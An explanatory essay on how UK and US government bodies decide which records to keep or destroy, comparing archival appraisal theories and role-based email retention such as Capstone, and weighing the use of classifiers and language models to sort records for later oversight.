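# Automated records classification and the evidence institutions keep for later oversight

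## How institutions decide which records to keep

Large organisations make and receive far more documents than they will ever need again, and they destroy most of them under written rules. Records management is the profession that writes and applies those rules. A record is information in any format, such as a letter, a spreadsheet, a text message or a row in a database, that an institution makes or receives in its business and keeps as evidence of that business. In a public body, a record is also public property. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) tells US agency staff that federal records belong to the government rather than to the individuals who wrote them.

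The rules for keeping records usually matter most to people outside the institution who examine it later: auditors, courts, public inquiries, legislators, historians and people who request records under information laws. These overseers can work only with what the institution kept. For most of the last century, clerks, officials and archivists chose what to keep by hand. Email and shared drives have since produced collections too large to sort that way, so institutions increasingly use software.

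### The path of one email

Suppose that in March 2026 an official in a British ministry emails a building firm to accept a higher price for repairing a bridge. The email is immediately a record because it documents a decision to spend public money, but whether anyone finds it later depends on where it is stored. Mostly in the 2000s, UK departments bought electronic document and records management systems, which are central stores with their own index. Alex Allan, a civil servant, found in the Cabinet Office's *Review of Government Digital Records* (2015) that departments expected each official to pick out the important messages, save them there and fill in fields describing them. Newer arrangements set retention rules for the place where files are stored. *AI Insights* (2025), the UK government's guide to managing accumulated files with AI, gives the example of the Department for Energy Security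 and Net Zero, where staff who want a new shared site fill in a form about its purpose and value. Software then gives the site a retention label that every file inside it inherits.

The label corresponds to a line in the ministry's retention schedule, an approved list that sets how long the institution keeps each kind of record and what happens to it then. For the bridge, the line might be "destroy six years after the contract ends". The choice of starting point matters because a person or program has to notice it. NARA's *Scheduling Records*, guidance for US agencies, recommends basing the period on either the record's age or a definite event, such as the closing of a case, so that a computer can read the date from the data attached to the file. NARA discourages "destroy when no longer needed", which leaves the decision to each user and is hard to automate. Staff who follow that instruction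 often keep records too long or destroy them too early.

If the contract ends in 2029, the six years run out in 2035. If the bridge fails in 2033 and an inquiry opens, the ministry must impose a legal hold, an order that suspends the destruction of anything the inquiry may need, whatever the schedule allows. Something similar happened in 2015, when the Goddard Inquiry into child sexual abuse asked departments not to destroy listed categories of files that might later become evidence. In the Cabinet Office review, Allan thought departments would be right to respond by keeping records until they were sure no investigation would need them. But a hold protects only records that still exist when it is imposed. A few departments had set their systems to delete emails automatically, after periods that varied widely, and could then recover them only from backups, at a cost and for a limited number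 of years.

Many files are never labelled, so people have to review them later. *AI Insights* recommends a first review five to ten years after creation, to clear out what the organisation no longer needs, and a second before the twentieth year, to decide whether to archive a record, destroy it or keep it in the department for a further fixed period. These reviews involve appraisal, which The National Archives, the official archive of the UK government, defines as separating records of continuing value from the rest, and selection, the later step of identifying those that deserve permanent preservation.

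The National Archives' *Records collection policy* covers records of the main policies and actions of government, of how government reaches decisions, and of the state's dealings with citizens and the physical environment. It excludes internal administration, routine case files and temporary papers. The bridge email looks routine because it records a price change on one repair contract. But the policy also covers events of significant contemporary controversy, and the bridge's failure may well be one, so the email's value depends on something that happened seven years after the official wrote it.

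If the reviewers reject the email, the ministry destroys it, and the destruction is complete only when no copy remains, including in backups, from which someone could recover the text. Staff should also record in a disposal log what they destroyed, when, under which rule and on whose authority. In *Records Review*, an earlier report to the Cabinet Secretary, Allan (2014) quotes the official code of practice, which sets as a minimum evidence that staff destroyed a specified type of record, of a specified age, under a specified provision of the schedule. A log that met only this minimum would not show that this particular email had existed. If the reviewers select the email, the ministry adds descriptive data, sends the file to The National Archives, and deletes its own copies once the archive confirms that it has safe custody.

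### Keeping a record and showing it

Selected records go through a separate step, which British officials call sensitivity review, before they are transferred to the archive. Reviewers look for material whose release would harm a person or the national interest, and decide whether the record goes to the archive open, goes there closed to the public, or stays in the department. The review determines who may see a record and should not affect whether the record is kept. The National Archives tells departments to select records for their value, regardless of sensitivity.

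A decision to close a record to the public can be reversed years later, unlike a decision to destroy one. Members of the public can request a closed record under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and whoever holds it must justify a refusal. A request for a destroyed record may turn up only a log entry, or nothing. Outsiders do little checking of closure decisions. Allan reports that the advisory council that vets closures considered over 3,600 applications in 2013-14 and queried 69. Reviewers also release records by mistake. One missed references to the SAS, a British special forces regiment, in papers about a 1984 Indian operation at the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and the papers became public, which led to Allan's 2014 review.

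Sensitivity review and deciding which records to keep need different software. A program that finds names and bank account numbers is useful in sensitivity review because most closures concern personal data, but a bank account number is little indication of whether a file is worth keeping.

### Who approves destruction

In the United States, federal agencies may not destroy a record until the Archivist of the United States, who heads NARA, has approved a schedule that covers it. Perlman recounts in *General Schedules and Federal Records* that under the National Archives Act of 1934, agencies needed approval from both the Archivist and Congress before they destroyed anything, and that by 1941 they were submitting much the same lists every year. The Records Disposal Act of 1943 let them obtain standing permission to destroy a type of record.

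Today the agency analyses its work, makes an inventory, and proposes whether each kind of record should be permanent or temporary and how long to keep it. A NARA appraiser questions the staff, may look at samples, negotiates changes, and then writes a report explaining why the proposal is appropriate, on which other NARA offices comment. If the proposal would allow the destruction of records that no schedule yet covers, or shorten the retention period for records already scheduled as temporary, NARA must publish a notice, and the public has 45 days to comment. After considering any comments, NARA sends the schedule to the Archivist for approval. NARA says simple schedules usually take six months or less, and large ones may take a year or more. NARA also issues General Records Schedules for administrative records common to most agencies. According to NARA's *What are the General Records Schedules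 (GRS)*, agencies must use these unless they can justify a schedule of their own.

By law, agencies must treat any record that no schedule covers as permanent, even if they simply neglected to schedule it. NARA can also withdraw its permission to destroy records if their destruction would harm the government's interests or individual rights. But approved schedules can require disposal as well as retention. Under *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the part of the US code that governs federal records, an agency whose records fall under both its own schedule and a general one must normally apply the shorter retention period.

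Under British law, government departments decide which records to keep. Section 3 of the *Public Records Act 1958* requires everyone responsible for public records to arrange the selection of those that ought to be permanently preserved, under the guidance and supervision of the Keeper of Public Records, who runs The National Archives. Selected records must reach the archive, or another approved repository, within 20 years of their creation. Departments phased in this limit, down from 30 years, over the decade from 2013. They normally destroy the records they reject. A department needs a minister's approval to hold a selected record past the deadline, and each year The National Archives collects figures on overdue records, with and without that approval, for its *Information Management Report*.

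The British archive has less power than the American one to stop records from being destroyed. Allan said in 2014 that the great majority of its communications with departments were voluntary guidance. He still thought the process for deciding what to destroy was reasonable, partly because he found large unexamined collections, which suggested that departments kept files by default.

The similarities between the two systems may matter more for automation than their differences. In both, outsiders mainly check the rules for how long to keep each kind of record. They seldom check whether a particular email was classified correctly. Clerks used to do this classification, then officials did, and now institutions are handing it to software.

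### What different overseers need

Auditors mostly examine recent, familiar kinds of business. In 2015-16 the UK's National Audit Office audited 368 sets of accounts and delivered 65 reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *Better Information for Better Government* (2017). Its staff need to trace decisions through to payments and check whether contractors did what they promised. Institutions can identify most of the relevant kinds of record in advance, and auditors stop needing them after some years, so retention schedules suit auditors fairly well. Auditors more often have trouble finding the records. Some departments have had to hire outside help to search unsorted files and reconstruct their dealings with a single firm.

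Courts and inquiries are much harder to plan for because they want every record on a topic or period chosen after the event. A gap damages the case or the institution's credibility. Allan mentions several embarrassing incidents in which departments gave evidence and later searches found more. Even trivial records can matter, since a meeting request that nobody would file may be the only proof of who was due to attend.

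Historians wait 20 years or longer and use a small part of the records, but they want the reasoning and the atmosphere as well as the decision. Allan's example is the comments that ministers write by hand on papers from their officials. These can look ephemeral at the time, but later readers value them because they show a minister's thinking. Many departments told him that private offices now circulate an email recording the minister's view instead. He thought this lost something of value, since these emails are rarely verbatim.

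People need records for different purposes, and archivists have built rival theories of value on those differences. A routine case file on one family, for example, falls outside The National Archives' collecting policy, and an auditor would rarely open it, but it might be the best evidence available to an inquiry into how officials treated such families. A measure of how accurately software picks out valuable files therefore depends on whose needs defined "valuable".

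### Why the paper system broke down

When ministries worked on paper, filing was part of the work. They had typing pools, cabinets, strict naming conventions and clerks who moved documents between desks, and each record was kept in one place. According to the Cabinet Office, when a file's short-term use ended, its owner destroyed it or sent it to the department's own store, and near the thirty-year mark specialists chose what went to The National Archives. Allan puts the usual share selected at between 2% and 5%, though the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office often sent a much larger share. The specialists could manage this because they judged whole files, each with a title and papers that formed an ordered account.

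Computers replaced the filing clerks, but the rules on keeping records stayed the same. For years departments told staff to print important documents and file the paper, a practice that lasted into the 2000s and longer in some places. Departments then asked officials to save documents in new central systems, but many officials found this a nuisance because their own folders were quicker to use and easier to search. Email made filing harder because it replaced phone calls as well as memos, so one inbox held decisions, lunch plans and out-of-office replies. A survey by The National Archives in 2012-13 found that two-thirds of departments could not search the emails on their servers or in their email archives. NARA staff told Allan that asking individuals to identify and file records had failed in the United States too.

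In Think Digital Partners' *Debunking big data* (2023), David Canning, the Cabinet Office's head of records, compared the records of almost every government department to a library with no index or shelves, only boxes of loose paper, with a truck delivering more boxes every day. He said his own department's records had been in that state until it began fixing them about four years earlier.

*Alexa, is this a historical record?*, a study from The National Archives by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, reports informal Cabinet Office estimates that the UK government holds 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents, about five petabytes (five million gigabytes) in all. It also gives a growth rate of around 9 billion documents a year. At ten seconds an item and 1,600 hours of work a year, one reviewer would need about 33,000 years to look once at each of those 19 billion items, and at the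 estimated growth rate the total would double in little more than two years. The estimates are rough, but manual review would be impractical even if they were much too high. *Archives in the cloud* (2024), from Archives New Zealand, reaches a similar conclusion about that country's much smaller government, where sorting by hand would probably take hundreds of years.

At the old selection rate of 2% to 5%, the archive would keep 380 million to 950 million of the 19 billion items. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues expect the digital share to be lower, because so much of the material is duplicate or trivial, but even 1% would be 190 million items, and somebody would have to find them among the other 99%. The archive's holdings of records created in digital form, apart from archived websites, came to about 31 terabytes in 2020, less than 1% of the estimated five petabytes. Departments have mostly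 coped by hand so far because the first big digital transfers come from years when officials still printed a lot, but larger volumes are coming. Keeping everything would avoid the sorting, but the Cabinet Office rejected that, mainly because data protection law forbids holding personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

### How software can decide

Software can sort files by date, deleting or transferring each one a fixed period after its creation or another event. It can also sort by place or owner, giving each file the rule of the site, folder or mailbox that holds it. US agencies do this when they keep the mailboxes of designated senior officials under the Capstone policy. Software can also score files using a lexicon (a weighted list of words and phrases) to separate those worth keeping from ROT (redundant, outdated or trivial material). A trained classifier learns from files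 that people have already labelled and predicts the labels of new ones. A language model can read a file or a whole folder and propose a label, or write a summary that a person uses to decide.

Sorting records by date or location doesn't require opening them, so errors come from whoever set the retention period or chose the label. One bad choice can affect everything in a site or mailbox. Word scores, classifiers and language models use the contents, and they can misclassify a single email even when the retention schedule is sound.

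## The case for judgement by archivists

Archivists have argued for about a century over how to judge a record's value, because people want records for different purposes. Most think a person has to make the judgement and answer for it, though they disagree about who that person should be and what standard they should use.

One example helps to compare their answers. Suppose that in 2026 an official refuses a man's claim for disability benefit, and the man does not appeal. The closed file holds his claim form, a doctor's report, the refusal letter, and an email in which a regional manager tells staff to refuse any claim whose medical report is more than six months old. Suppose also that the instruction was unlawful, that it caused 2,000 of the 100,000 refusals across the country that year, and that nobody outside the office knew about it until a public inquiry began in 2040.

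### Leaving the choice to the office

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, the British archivist who wrote the *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), wanted archivists to stay out of deciding which records to keep. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, traces this to Jenkinson's account of why old records deserve trust. Officials write a letter to get something done and file it in case they need it again. A historian can trust the letter as evidence because it wasn't written for historians. Once an archivist picks out the important papers, the collection also reflects the archivist's opinions, and a reader cannot tell how much. Jenkinson added that nobody can predict what later researchers will want, and that historians who advised on the choice would favour their own subjects.

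Hilary Jenkinson concluded that only the office that made the records could legitimately destroy them, and that it should consider only its own business needs in doing so. His "Golden Rule" was that if an accident wiped out the entire staff, their successors should be able to carry on from the papers with as little trouble as possible.

Under this rule the benefits office would keep the man's file while he could still challenge the refusal or claim again. Then it would destroy the file, since new staff could run the office with just the rule book, the register of decisions and any instruction still in force. The inquiry would learn how the office worked, and perhaps find one line about the man, from papers that nobody had kept with an inquiry in mind. It would find the manager's email only if the instruction was still in force or someone had filed a copy with the rules.

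Jenkinson's rule required the office to decide for practical reasons, without thinking about the history it was leaving behind. A manager who suspects that an instruction was unlawful can't easily do that. In *Uberlieferungsbildung*, a lecture that draws on his career at the German Federal Archives, Booms (1991) said he had learned to distrust officials' advice about their own records. Many, he said, were timid and would rather destroy everything they had worked on, and many others wanted to keep it all. Late in his career Jenkinson accepted that somebody would have to select records for research, but he still denied that this was the archivist's job.

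### Judging value to outsiders

Theodore Schellenberg, who worked at the US National Archives, thought archivists had to select because there were too many records to keep. Tschan reports that the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) set out how to choose among them. He distinguished the primary value of records to the office that made them from their secondary value to everyone else. He divided secondary value into evidential value, which is what the records show about how an agency organised itself and did its work, and informational value, which is what they show about the people, places and events the agency dealt with.

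To judge evidential value, an archivist studies the whole agency and works out which offices made the decisions and which carried them out. The National Archives bulletin gives a rule of thumb that the lower an office is in the hierarchy, the less valuable its records are. For work near the bottom, such as deciding individual claims, Schellenberg thought it was usually enough to keep summaries, a selection of significant cases and a few typical ones. His colleague Philip Bauer argued that little would be lost, because important departures from normal practice usually get reported upwards or never reach the local files. The wartime Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing, kept less than 1% of the records of its main programmes by choosing certain kinds of record at each level, from national to local.

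The tests of informational value are whether the information exists elsewhere, whether the record holds a lot of it in usable form, and whether the information is important. In *Informational Values*, another chapter of the bulletin, Schellenberg (1956) concluded that most records about individuals are useful for research only in aggregate, unless the person is notable. He also asked how an archivist could know who would become notable among the millions of people in current files.

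In the example, the archivist would keep the annual statistics, the national manual and perhaps five typical refusals. The inquiry would learn that the government refused 100,000 claims and what the official grounds were. If the archivist picked the five files at random, there would be about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that at least one showed the six-month instruction. An archivist who looked for typical files would probably do worse, since the instruction departed from normal practice. The method would then work only if Bauer was right that such departures get reported upwards, but this manager had good reason not to report the instruction.

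Schellenberg warned that agencies' periodic reports contain little that is unfavourable to the agency, and that the more important a matter is, the less likely it is to be fully recorded, because people settle such matters in meetings or by telephone. But he thought an accountable government should at least keep evidence of how it worked, whether or not anyone had yet asked for it.

### Taking the standard from society

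Booms (1972), in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, reviewed decades of German attempts to find a standard for valuing records and concluded that archivists had mostly fallen back on the importance of the state. He objected to ranking records by the status of the office that produced them, arguing that one cannot assume a president's office produces more significant records than a social security office much lower in the hierarchy. He also thought archivists would have to be clairvoyant to guess what future historians would want. In his view, a record has no value in itself, and archivists judge its value using ideas they absorb from their own society, mostly without noticing.

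He proposed that archivists judge records by what mattered to people living when officials wrote them. A team of archivists would read the opinions published at the time, list the events and controversies people thought important, and keep the files that best documented them. An advisory board would review this "documentation plan", and the archive would publish it so that scholars could criticise it.

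If newspapers had reported widely on unfair benefit refusals in 2026, the plan would have listed the subject, and archivists would have searched local offices for files like the man's. But nobody outside the office knew about the instruction, so the inquiry might find plenty of material on that year's public debates and very little on a scandal the public had not yet discovered.

Booms admitted in 1991 that no western European archive had ever used his plan. East German archivists had attacked him in print for years, but they had secretly written a plan of the same kind and finished it in 1984. Their newspapers printed little except what the ruling party ordered, so their plan portrayed a country at the highest stage of socialism when its economy was close to ruin. They told Booms that they had never used it to judge a file, because it was too abstract.

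By then Booms had simplified his method. Archivists would write a short chronicle of the period, work out which office was mainly responsible for each activity, and keep that office's files while destroying most of the copies and contributions held elsewhere. This second step alone led the German Federal Archives to reject about 60% of the ministries' files. For long runs of similar case files, he used a mechanical sample. For example, he took every file under names beginning with "La", for every fifth year, from the office that ran health benefits for public employees.

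Samples like these suit an inquiry much better than a few typical cases. If an archive kept 1% of the 100,000 refusals at random, it would have 1,000 files, and about 20 would show the six-month instruction. The inquiry could prove that the practice existed and estimate that it affected between 1,100 and 2,900 people. But about 1,980 of the 2,000 people affected would have no file to support a claim for compensation. A sample by surname is also less reliable than a random one, because surnames vary with region and family origin.

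### Judging functions before files

The Canadian archivist Terry Cook developed another approach, macroappraisal, which Canada's national archive adopted. An archivist using it first asks which government functions and programmes interact with and influence society most, and only then examines the records. Tschan describes this as a shift of attention from the content of records to the circumstances in which people make them. Cook agreed with Booms that archivists give records their value, but he wanted them to study what institutions do instead of surveying public opinion.

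Refusing benefits is an important function by this standard, because it directly affects some of the people who depend most on government. The low rank of the office would not count against its records. An archivist who followed Cook would probably keep the policy papers, the manuals, the files on appeals and complaints, and a good sample of refused claims. The man did not appeal, so his own file would survive only if the sample included it. But the inquiry would have a better chance of finding the manager's instruction than under Schellenberg's rule, and the archivist would not have needed to know in 2026 that anything was wrong.

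Two archival scholars whom Tschan quotes doubted that this solves the problem of value. Luciana Duranti argued that judging the source is still a way of judging the content, since it assumes that important sources produce important records. Terry Eastwood asked what the source was important in relation to. Cook's answer was the source's effect on society, but assessing that effect also requires a value judgement. The practical advantage of judging sources is that an archivist makes a few large judgements, each covering thousands of files, and can write down the reasons for each.

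### People missing from the record

Other archivists worry about what none of these methods can recover. Gerald Ham argued in 1975 that selection guided by research interests was too biased to reflect the diversity of society and left the archivist "nothing more than a weathervane". Writers on archives call the resulting gaps "silences". *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection* (Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues, 2022) connects them to archivists' power to decide which communities and histories a nation remembers.

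Even if an archive keeps the man's file, the file will have gaps. Apart from his claim form, it holds only what officials and a doctor wrote about him. A woman who gave up halfway through the form has no file, and neither does anyone whom staff discouraged over the telephone. An archivist who takes these gaps seriously would ask who is missing from the benefit records, look for them elsewhere, such as in the papers of advice charities, and record what the office destroyed.

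In *The Two Machines*, an essay about the US National Archives, MetaArchivist argues that such notes matter more once people use AI to search archives. The National Archives estimates that only 1% to 3% of federal records are permanent. A search tool can find connections among those records, but not connections that depended on a destroyed file, and its users may mistake the surviving records for a complete account. MetaArchivist recommends that archives keep evidence of what they chose to destroy. The 2040 inquiry would then at least know that the refusal files for 2026 had existed and that somebody had approved their destruction.

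### Training software on past selections

Software could learn from archivists' past decisions which records to select, but many archivists distrust this because a classifier trained on those decisions will repeat the priorities behind them. In the National Archives' study of commercial tools, for example, Kuppili Venkata and colleagues gave suppliers 118,677 of the archive's own files, covered by 20 retention schedules, four of which marked records for permanent preservation. Each file had inherited its label from its folder, so the software learned the judgements that records staff had made about folders, including any mistakes.

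A questionable priority can have lasting effects. In its 1954 report, Britain's Grigg committee adopted much of Jenkinson's advice on how offices should register and schedule their files. It also held that departments should not keep records for the sake of family history. British archivists later reversed that judgement, but they could not recover the files that departments had already destroyed. Schellenberg took a different view two years after the report, writing that archivists obviously had to preserve records of vital interest to genealogists, and that people used the old US census schedules mostly to trace their families.

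If a department had trained a classifier on choices that reviewers made while the committee's rule applied, nearly all the benefit files, full of names, birth dates and addresses, would carry the label "destroy". The software would learn to treat personal details as a sign of low value. It would score well when tested against other choices from the same years, because those choices would contain the same bias. The man's granddaughter would find no record of him when she looked in 2070.

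Priorities can also change quickly. An archivist from Dresden told Booms's 1991 conference that, within a year and a half of the fall of communism, many things she had once thought important no longer seemed so, and vice versa. A classifier trained on her earlier choices would have kept applying them until someone retrained it. The training material is also incomplete, because files that reviewers rejected decades ago no longer exist. For examples of rejected files, developers can usually use only those that nobody has destroyed yet.

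People who favour software have good replies. Human reviewers applied the Grigg rule too. Reviewers also differ from one another and often leave no record of their reasons, and Booms thought their sense of importance was largely unconscious. Around 1940, German archivists had already declared selection by "fingertip feeling" discredited. Nobody can retest a reviewer's judgement after the reviewer has retired, but someone can at least run a classifier again on the same files and see what it does.

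Schellenberg, however, thought complete consistency in judging informational value was both impossible and undesirable, because when archivists disagree, one may keep what another throws away. If every department used the same trained model, the same mistake would occur everywhere and no stray copy would survive. General retention schedules already carry some of this risk, since they apply one rule to many agencies, but anyone can read and dispute a schedule, while a classifier's weights are much harder to read or dispute.

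The best reply is that software need not learn from past choices. A department can give a language model its written selection policy and have it apply the policy to each file. If the department drops a rule against keeping files for family history, it can edit the policy and rerun the model on the files it still holds. This largely answers the Grigg objection, but it relies on the department being able to write down what it wants, which archivists have found difficult.

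An American wartime agency tried to pull out its "policy documents" one by one and arrange them in a separate file under library subject numbers. Schellenberg thought nobody could have defined the category well enough for this to work, because a definition broad enough to catch every important paper would have been largely meaningless. He also thought that papers lose much of their meaning when they are removed from the files of the office that created them. The manager's email, for example, is a dull note about the age of medical reports when read on its own, and its significance appears only beside the refusals that follow from it.

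When records are kept in folders, a modern language model can read a whole folder, so it has a better chance of classifying them correctly than a clerk with loose papers. In the test at The National Archives, Kuppili Venkata and colleagues asked suppliers to use only the content of each file. They expected folder and department names alone to give very accurate results, and they wanted to imitate the disorganised drives that departments actually have. Those drives often lack the context that archivists rely on, so a human reviewer would not have it either.

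### What archivists recommend for AI

Bayeck and colleagues wrote their recommendations after a webinar in March 2022, which the International Council on Archives sponsored and 81 people attended. The organisers had hoped to produce guidelines or a framework, but decided that institutions and their records differ too much for one, so they offered questions and advice instead. They advised an archive to ask first whether its problem needs AI, and to find out who owns the records and what permissions it needs. They also recommended adapting commercial products that companies usually build without involving archivists, training staff in how the software works, trying it on a small set of records first, and agreeing on measures of success that suit the archive's own collections. Bayeck and colleagues expected AI to have more potential in selection than in appraisal, and believed that people would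 remain critical to both.

Most of this is sensible advice for buying any complicated software, but it doesn't cover who should be responsible when a file is mishandled. The National Archives, however, assumed in its study that records managers would still make the final decision on permanent preservation. One product it tested only suggested labels, which a records manager had to approve or correct.

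More recent advice gives software a larger role. In interviews for *Sifting the Digital Heap* (Jaillant, Kidd and Zhao, 2026), a study of AI in government archives, people repeatedly said that manual processing had become unrealistic. One interviewee, John Sheridan of The National Archives, described a series of sieves in which simple tools would first filter files, for instance by type, and machine learning and language models would then bring the more valuable material to experts. The study recommends a framework covering a system's purpose, transparency, human oversight, security and accountability. It also recommends that The National Archives lead a national strategy, so that departments don't each write their own rules.

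The order of the sieves matters a great deal in the example, because an early one might drop the man's file as a routine form with standard attachments, and the expert at the end would never see it. Experts can correct the software's mistakes only in the files that reach them. They would also need to check samples of the rejected files, and somebody would have to delay destruction until they had done so.

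Even a 1% selection from the British government's files contains 190 million items, which would take one person about 330 years to check at ten seconds each. Checking the estimated yearly growth would occupy roughly 156 more people full time. Ten seconds might be enough to approve a label, but not to notice that a note about medical reports explains a whole batch of refusals.

American practice puts the human judgement earlier, in the schedules. MetaArchivist describes how NARA publishes its approved general schedules as a data file that records software can import. People decide each rule once, and software applies it to any number of files. As in macroappraisal, archivists judge whole classes of records, which they have time to do properly. If they decided to keep a random sample of refused claims, software could draw the sample and destroy the rest without judging the value of any single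 file.

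## The case for deciding by office or role

A rule for a whole class of records works only if somebody has first put each file in the right class, and hardly anybody does this with email. Some records managers therefore want archivists, officials and programs to stop judging documents one by one. They would decide in advance whose accounts and which teams' sites matter, then treat everything in the same account or site alike. Maryland State Archives' *Email Management Guidance* gives the usual reason, that there is too much email to review message by message.

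Like Schellenberg, these managers rank records by the office that produced them, so Booms's objection to such rankings applies to them too.

### How Capstone works

The best-known version is Capstone, which NARA proposed to US agencies in 2013 and backed with a general schedule for email in 2015. Agencies may choose whether to adopt it. NARA's *The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015) lists an increase in the amount of permanently valuable email that reaches the archive as one of Capstone's benefits.

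An agency that adopts Capstone starts by listing positions, not people. NARA's *General Records Schedule 6.1* (2023) sets out ten categories that the list must cover. They include the head of the agency, the second tier of management, and the deputies and staff assistants of both, as well as the chief officers for finance, information and operations, directors of significant programme offices, regional heads, and senior advisers and oversight officials such as general counsels and inspectors general. The agency must also list any other post that the president fills with the Senate's consent, and any other position whose holder mostly creates permanent records about policy or critical work. Each bureau inside a cabinet department counts as a separate agency, so its head goes on the list too.

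The agency lists these positions on a form, the NA-1005, and may not use the schedule until NARA approves the form. It must seek approval again at least every four years. NARA has published the approved forms online since October 2019, according to its introductory page for agencies, *General Records Schedule (GRS) 6.1*.

The agency then keeps the email that each listed official sends and receives while in the post, including email in any account that an assistant runs. Officials who do government business on a personal account have 20 days to copy the messages to an official one. Acting officials are included if they serve for more than 60 days. Messages from before a promotion follow the rule for the earlier job. The accounts go to NARA after 15 to 30 years, or later if they need declassifying. Before the transfer, the agency should remove spam, mass mailings and personal messages, by hand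 or with software.

Everyone else's email is temporary. The agency deletes most of it after seven years, and deletes email from support staff, such as clerks and customer service workers, after three. The agency can keep messages longer if it needs them for its work, and it can mark individual messages in a temporary account as permanent.

NARA's *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision, reports that by June 2026 NARA had approved more than 19,500 positions as permanent and reviewed more than 550 forms over two rounds of submissions. NARA had found that agencies interpreted the ten categories inconsistently. The draft, which agencies could not yet use, would drop purely administrative assistants and let agencies leave out some positions whose email is "substantially captured" in the accounts of the people they report to. It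 would also make 25 years the standard time before transfer. NARA expects the changes to remove about 10% of the permanent positions, or nearly 2,000, but will not know until agencies resubmit their forms in early 2027.

### Extending the rule to chat

In January 2023 NARA extended Capstone beyond email, as the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Electronic Messages from High-Level Officials Through Capstone* describes. Agencies may now apply the same list of positions to text messages, chat linked to an email system, and messages in outside apps. The general schedule excludes voicemail, direct messages on social media, and chat inside video-conferencing and collaboration platforms, so agencies need another approved schedule for those. An official who discusses one decision by text and in the chat window of a video meeting may therefore create two records under different rules.

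Few agencies seem to have made the change. In NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*, 55% of agencies said they were using the approved Capstone schedule for these other messages. NARA checked and found that 47% of those answers were wrong, so about 29% of agencies were using it. NARA thought the agencies that answered incorrectly might not know what the extension required.

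### Rules for mailboxes and sites in Britain

The Cabinet Office also keeps mailboxes by rank, but with different time limits. It keeps the mailboxes of ministers and permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) permanently, according to *Cabinet Office*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Oppong-Asare, 2025). It keeps those of other senior staff, roughly directors and above, for seven years after they leave the post, then selects the records of historic value. It destroys all other mailboxes twelve months after their owners leave, unless they are needed for an inquiry or court case. Thomas-Symonds (2026) referred a questioner back to the same policy in a later ministerial answer, also titled *Cabinet Office*.

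The American retention period for junior staff's email starts with each message, while the British one starts when the person leaves. A junior official who stays for twenty years may therefore have twenty years of email on file in Britain but only seven in the United States. If a British junior official resigns soon after sending a message, however, it is kept for only a year or so.

For shared files, *AI Insights* recommends setting the retention rule when a team gets its site, or as soon as possible afterwards. The energy department's SharePoint sites, described earlier, get their labels this way, and the system removes each file at its "use by" date without anybody reading it.

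A department can simplify this further by assigning each team to a short-, medium- or long-term retention band, which any new site or account for that team inherits. Teams working on key policies might go in the long band and teams providing internal services in the medium or short one. *AI Insights* gives an adjustable example in which the most important 10-20% of sites and accounts go in the long band and the least important 40-50% in the short one. It also advises recording the team's name and role and the date the site opened, because cloud systems have no general filing plan to explain what a site was for.

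The weakness of deciding by office or role is that people choose the rule before the work happens. A site opened for routine maintenance may, three years later, hold the only papers on an accident.

### Lappin's argument for leaving email where it is

James Lappin, a records researcher whose doctoral project The National Archives funded, has defended this approach using archival theory. *Rival records management models in an era of partial automation* (Lappin, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that a records system must capture records and organise them, ideally by the piece of business they belong to.

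Paper registries could capture each letter and file it under the matter it concerned, because a clerk could intercept it before it reached the reader. Email goes straight to the recipient, so a clerk can't intercept it. The system files every message at once, but under the sender's and recipient's accounts instead of under the matter, such as a bridge contract or a benefit claim.

Archivists proposed two remedies in the 1990s. David Bearman, an American archival theorist, wanted to build record-keeping into the software people worked with, for instance by making people assign each email to a business process before sending it. This took time on every message, and few organisations adopted it. Luciana Duranti's research led to separate central stores, which depend on staff choosing to move important messages into them. Either might have worked for a modest volume of email. But the White House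 handled 32 million emails under Clinton, more than 200 million under George W. Bush and more than 300 million under Obama.

An organisation therefore has to choose between a well-organised store that holds only some of its email and badly organised mailboxes that hold nearly all of it. Lappin and colleagues prefer the mailboxes for email, but recommend central stores for documents and dedicated systems for routine, high-volume work. They also argue that keeping whole accounts respects archival principles. An archivist who knows what job someone did can connect the account to that work. Jenkinson wanted archives to preserve the order in which an office kept its papers, and for officials who work from their inboxes, that is the order of the inbox.

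The main alternative in Britain is to delete email from accounts after a fixed period and ask staff to save what matters. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, does this with emails received since April 2025, deleting them from inboxes after a year. In *The defensible deletion of government email*, Lappin, Jackson and colleagues (2018) predicted that such a policy would work for departments even if staff filed haphazardly, as long as officials could see their own emails for long enough to do their jobs. It would work for wider society only if staff consistently saved business email elsewhere, and experience in Britain and America suggests they don't. Under Capstone, senior officials' email survives even if nobody files anything.

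The 2021 argument holds only while software can file email automatically by account but cannot reliably file it by business activity. Language models are well suited to filing by activity, although *AI Insights* reported no known mature use in UK government, as of November 2025, of trained classifiers that label files in live Microsoft 365 systems. If such tools become dependable, it will be harder to justify leaving email in a poor filing structure. Other reasons for deciding by role would remain, such as how easily outsiders can check the rule.

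### A warning that nobody passed on

The bridge repair shows how the approach can lose evidence. Suppose that in March 2026 a junior engineer at the ministry emails her manager to say that the building firm is fitting weaker bolts than the contract specifies. The manager thinks she is fussing and tells nobody. The bridge fails in the summer of 2033, and investigators try to find out whether anyone had warned the ministry.

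If the ministry followed the American schedule and neither of them held a listed position, it would have deleted both copies in March 2033, a few months before the inquiry could impose a legal hold. Under the Cabinet Office's rule, it would have deleted the last copy in 2031 if she left in 2028 and he left in 2030. The senior mailboxes would survive but contain nothing about the bolts, so the inquiry might reasonably conclude that nobody had noticed the problem.

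Inquiries often need to find out why senior people were not told about a problem. A rule based on rank keeps the records of what senior people knew, but deletes the records of junior staff that show what was never passed on to them.

A rule based on sites would work better here. If the engineer had posted her warning on the repair project's site, and that site had the retention rule for the bridge contract, the warning would have been kept until 2035. But people often raise awkward matters with their manager privately, by email.

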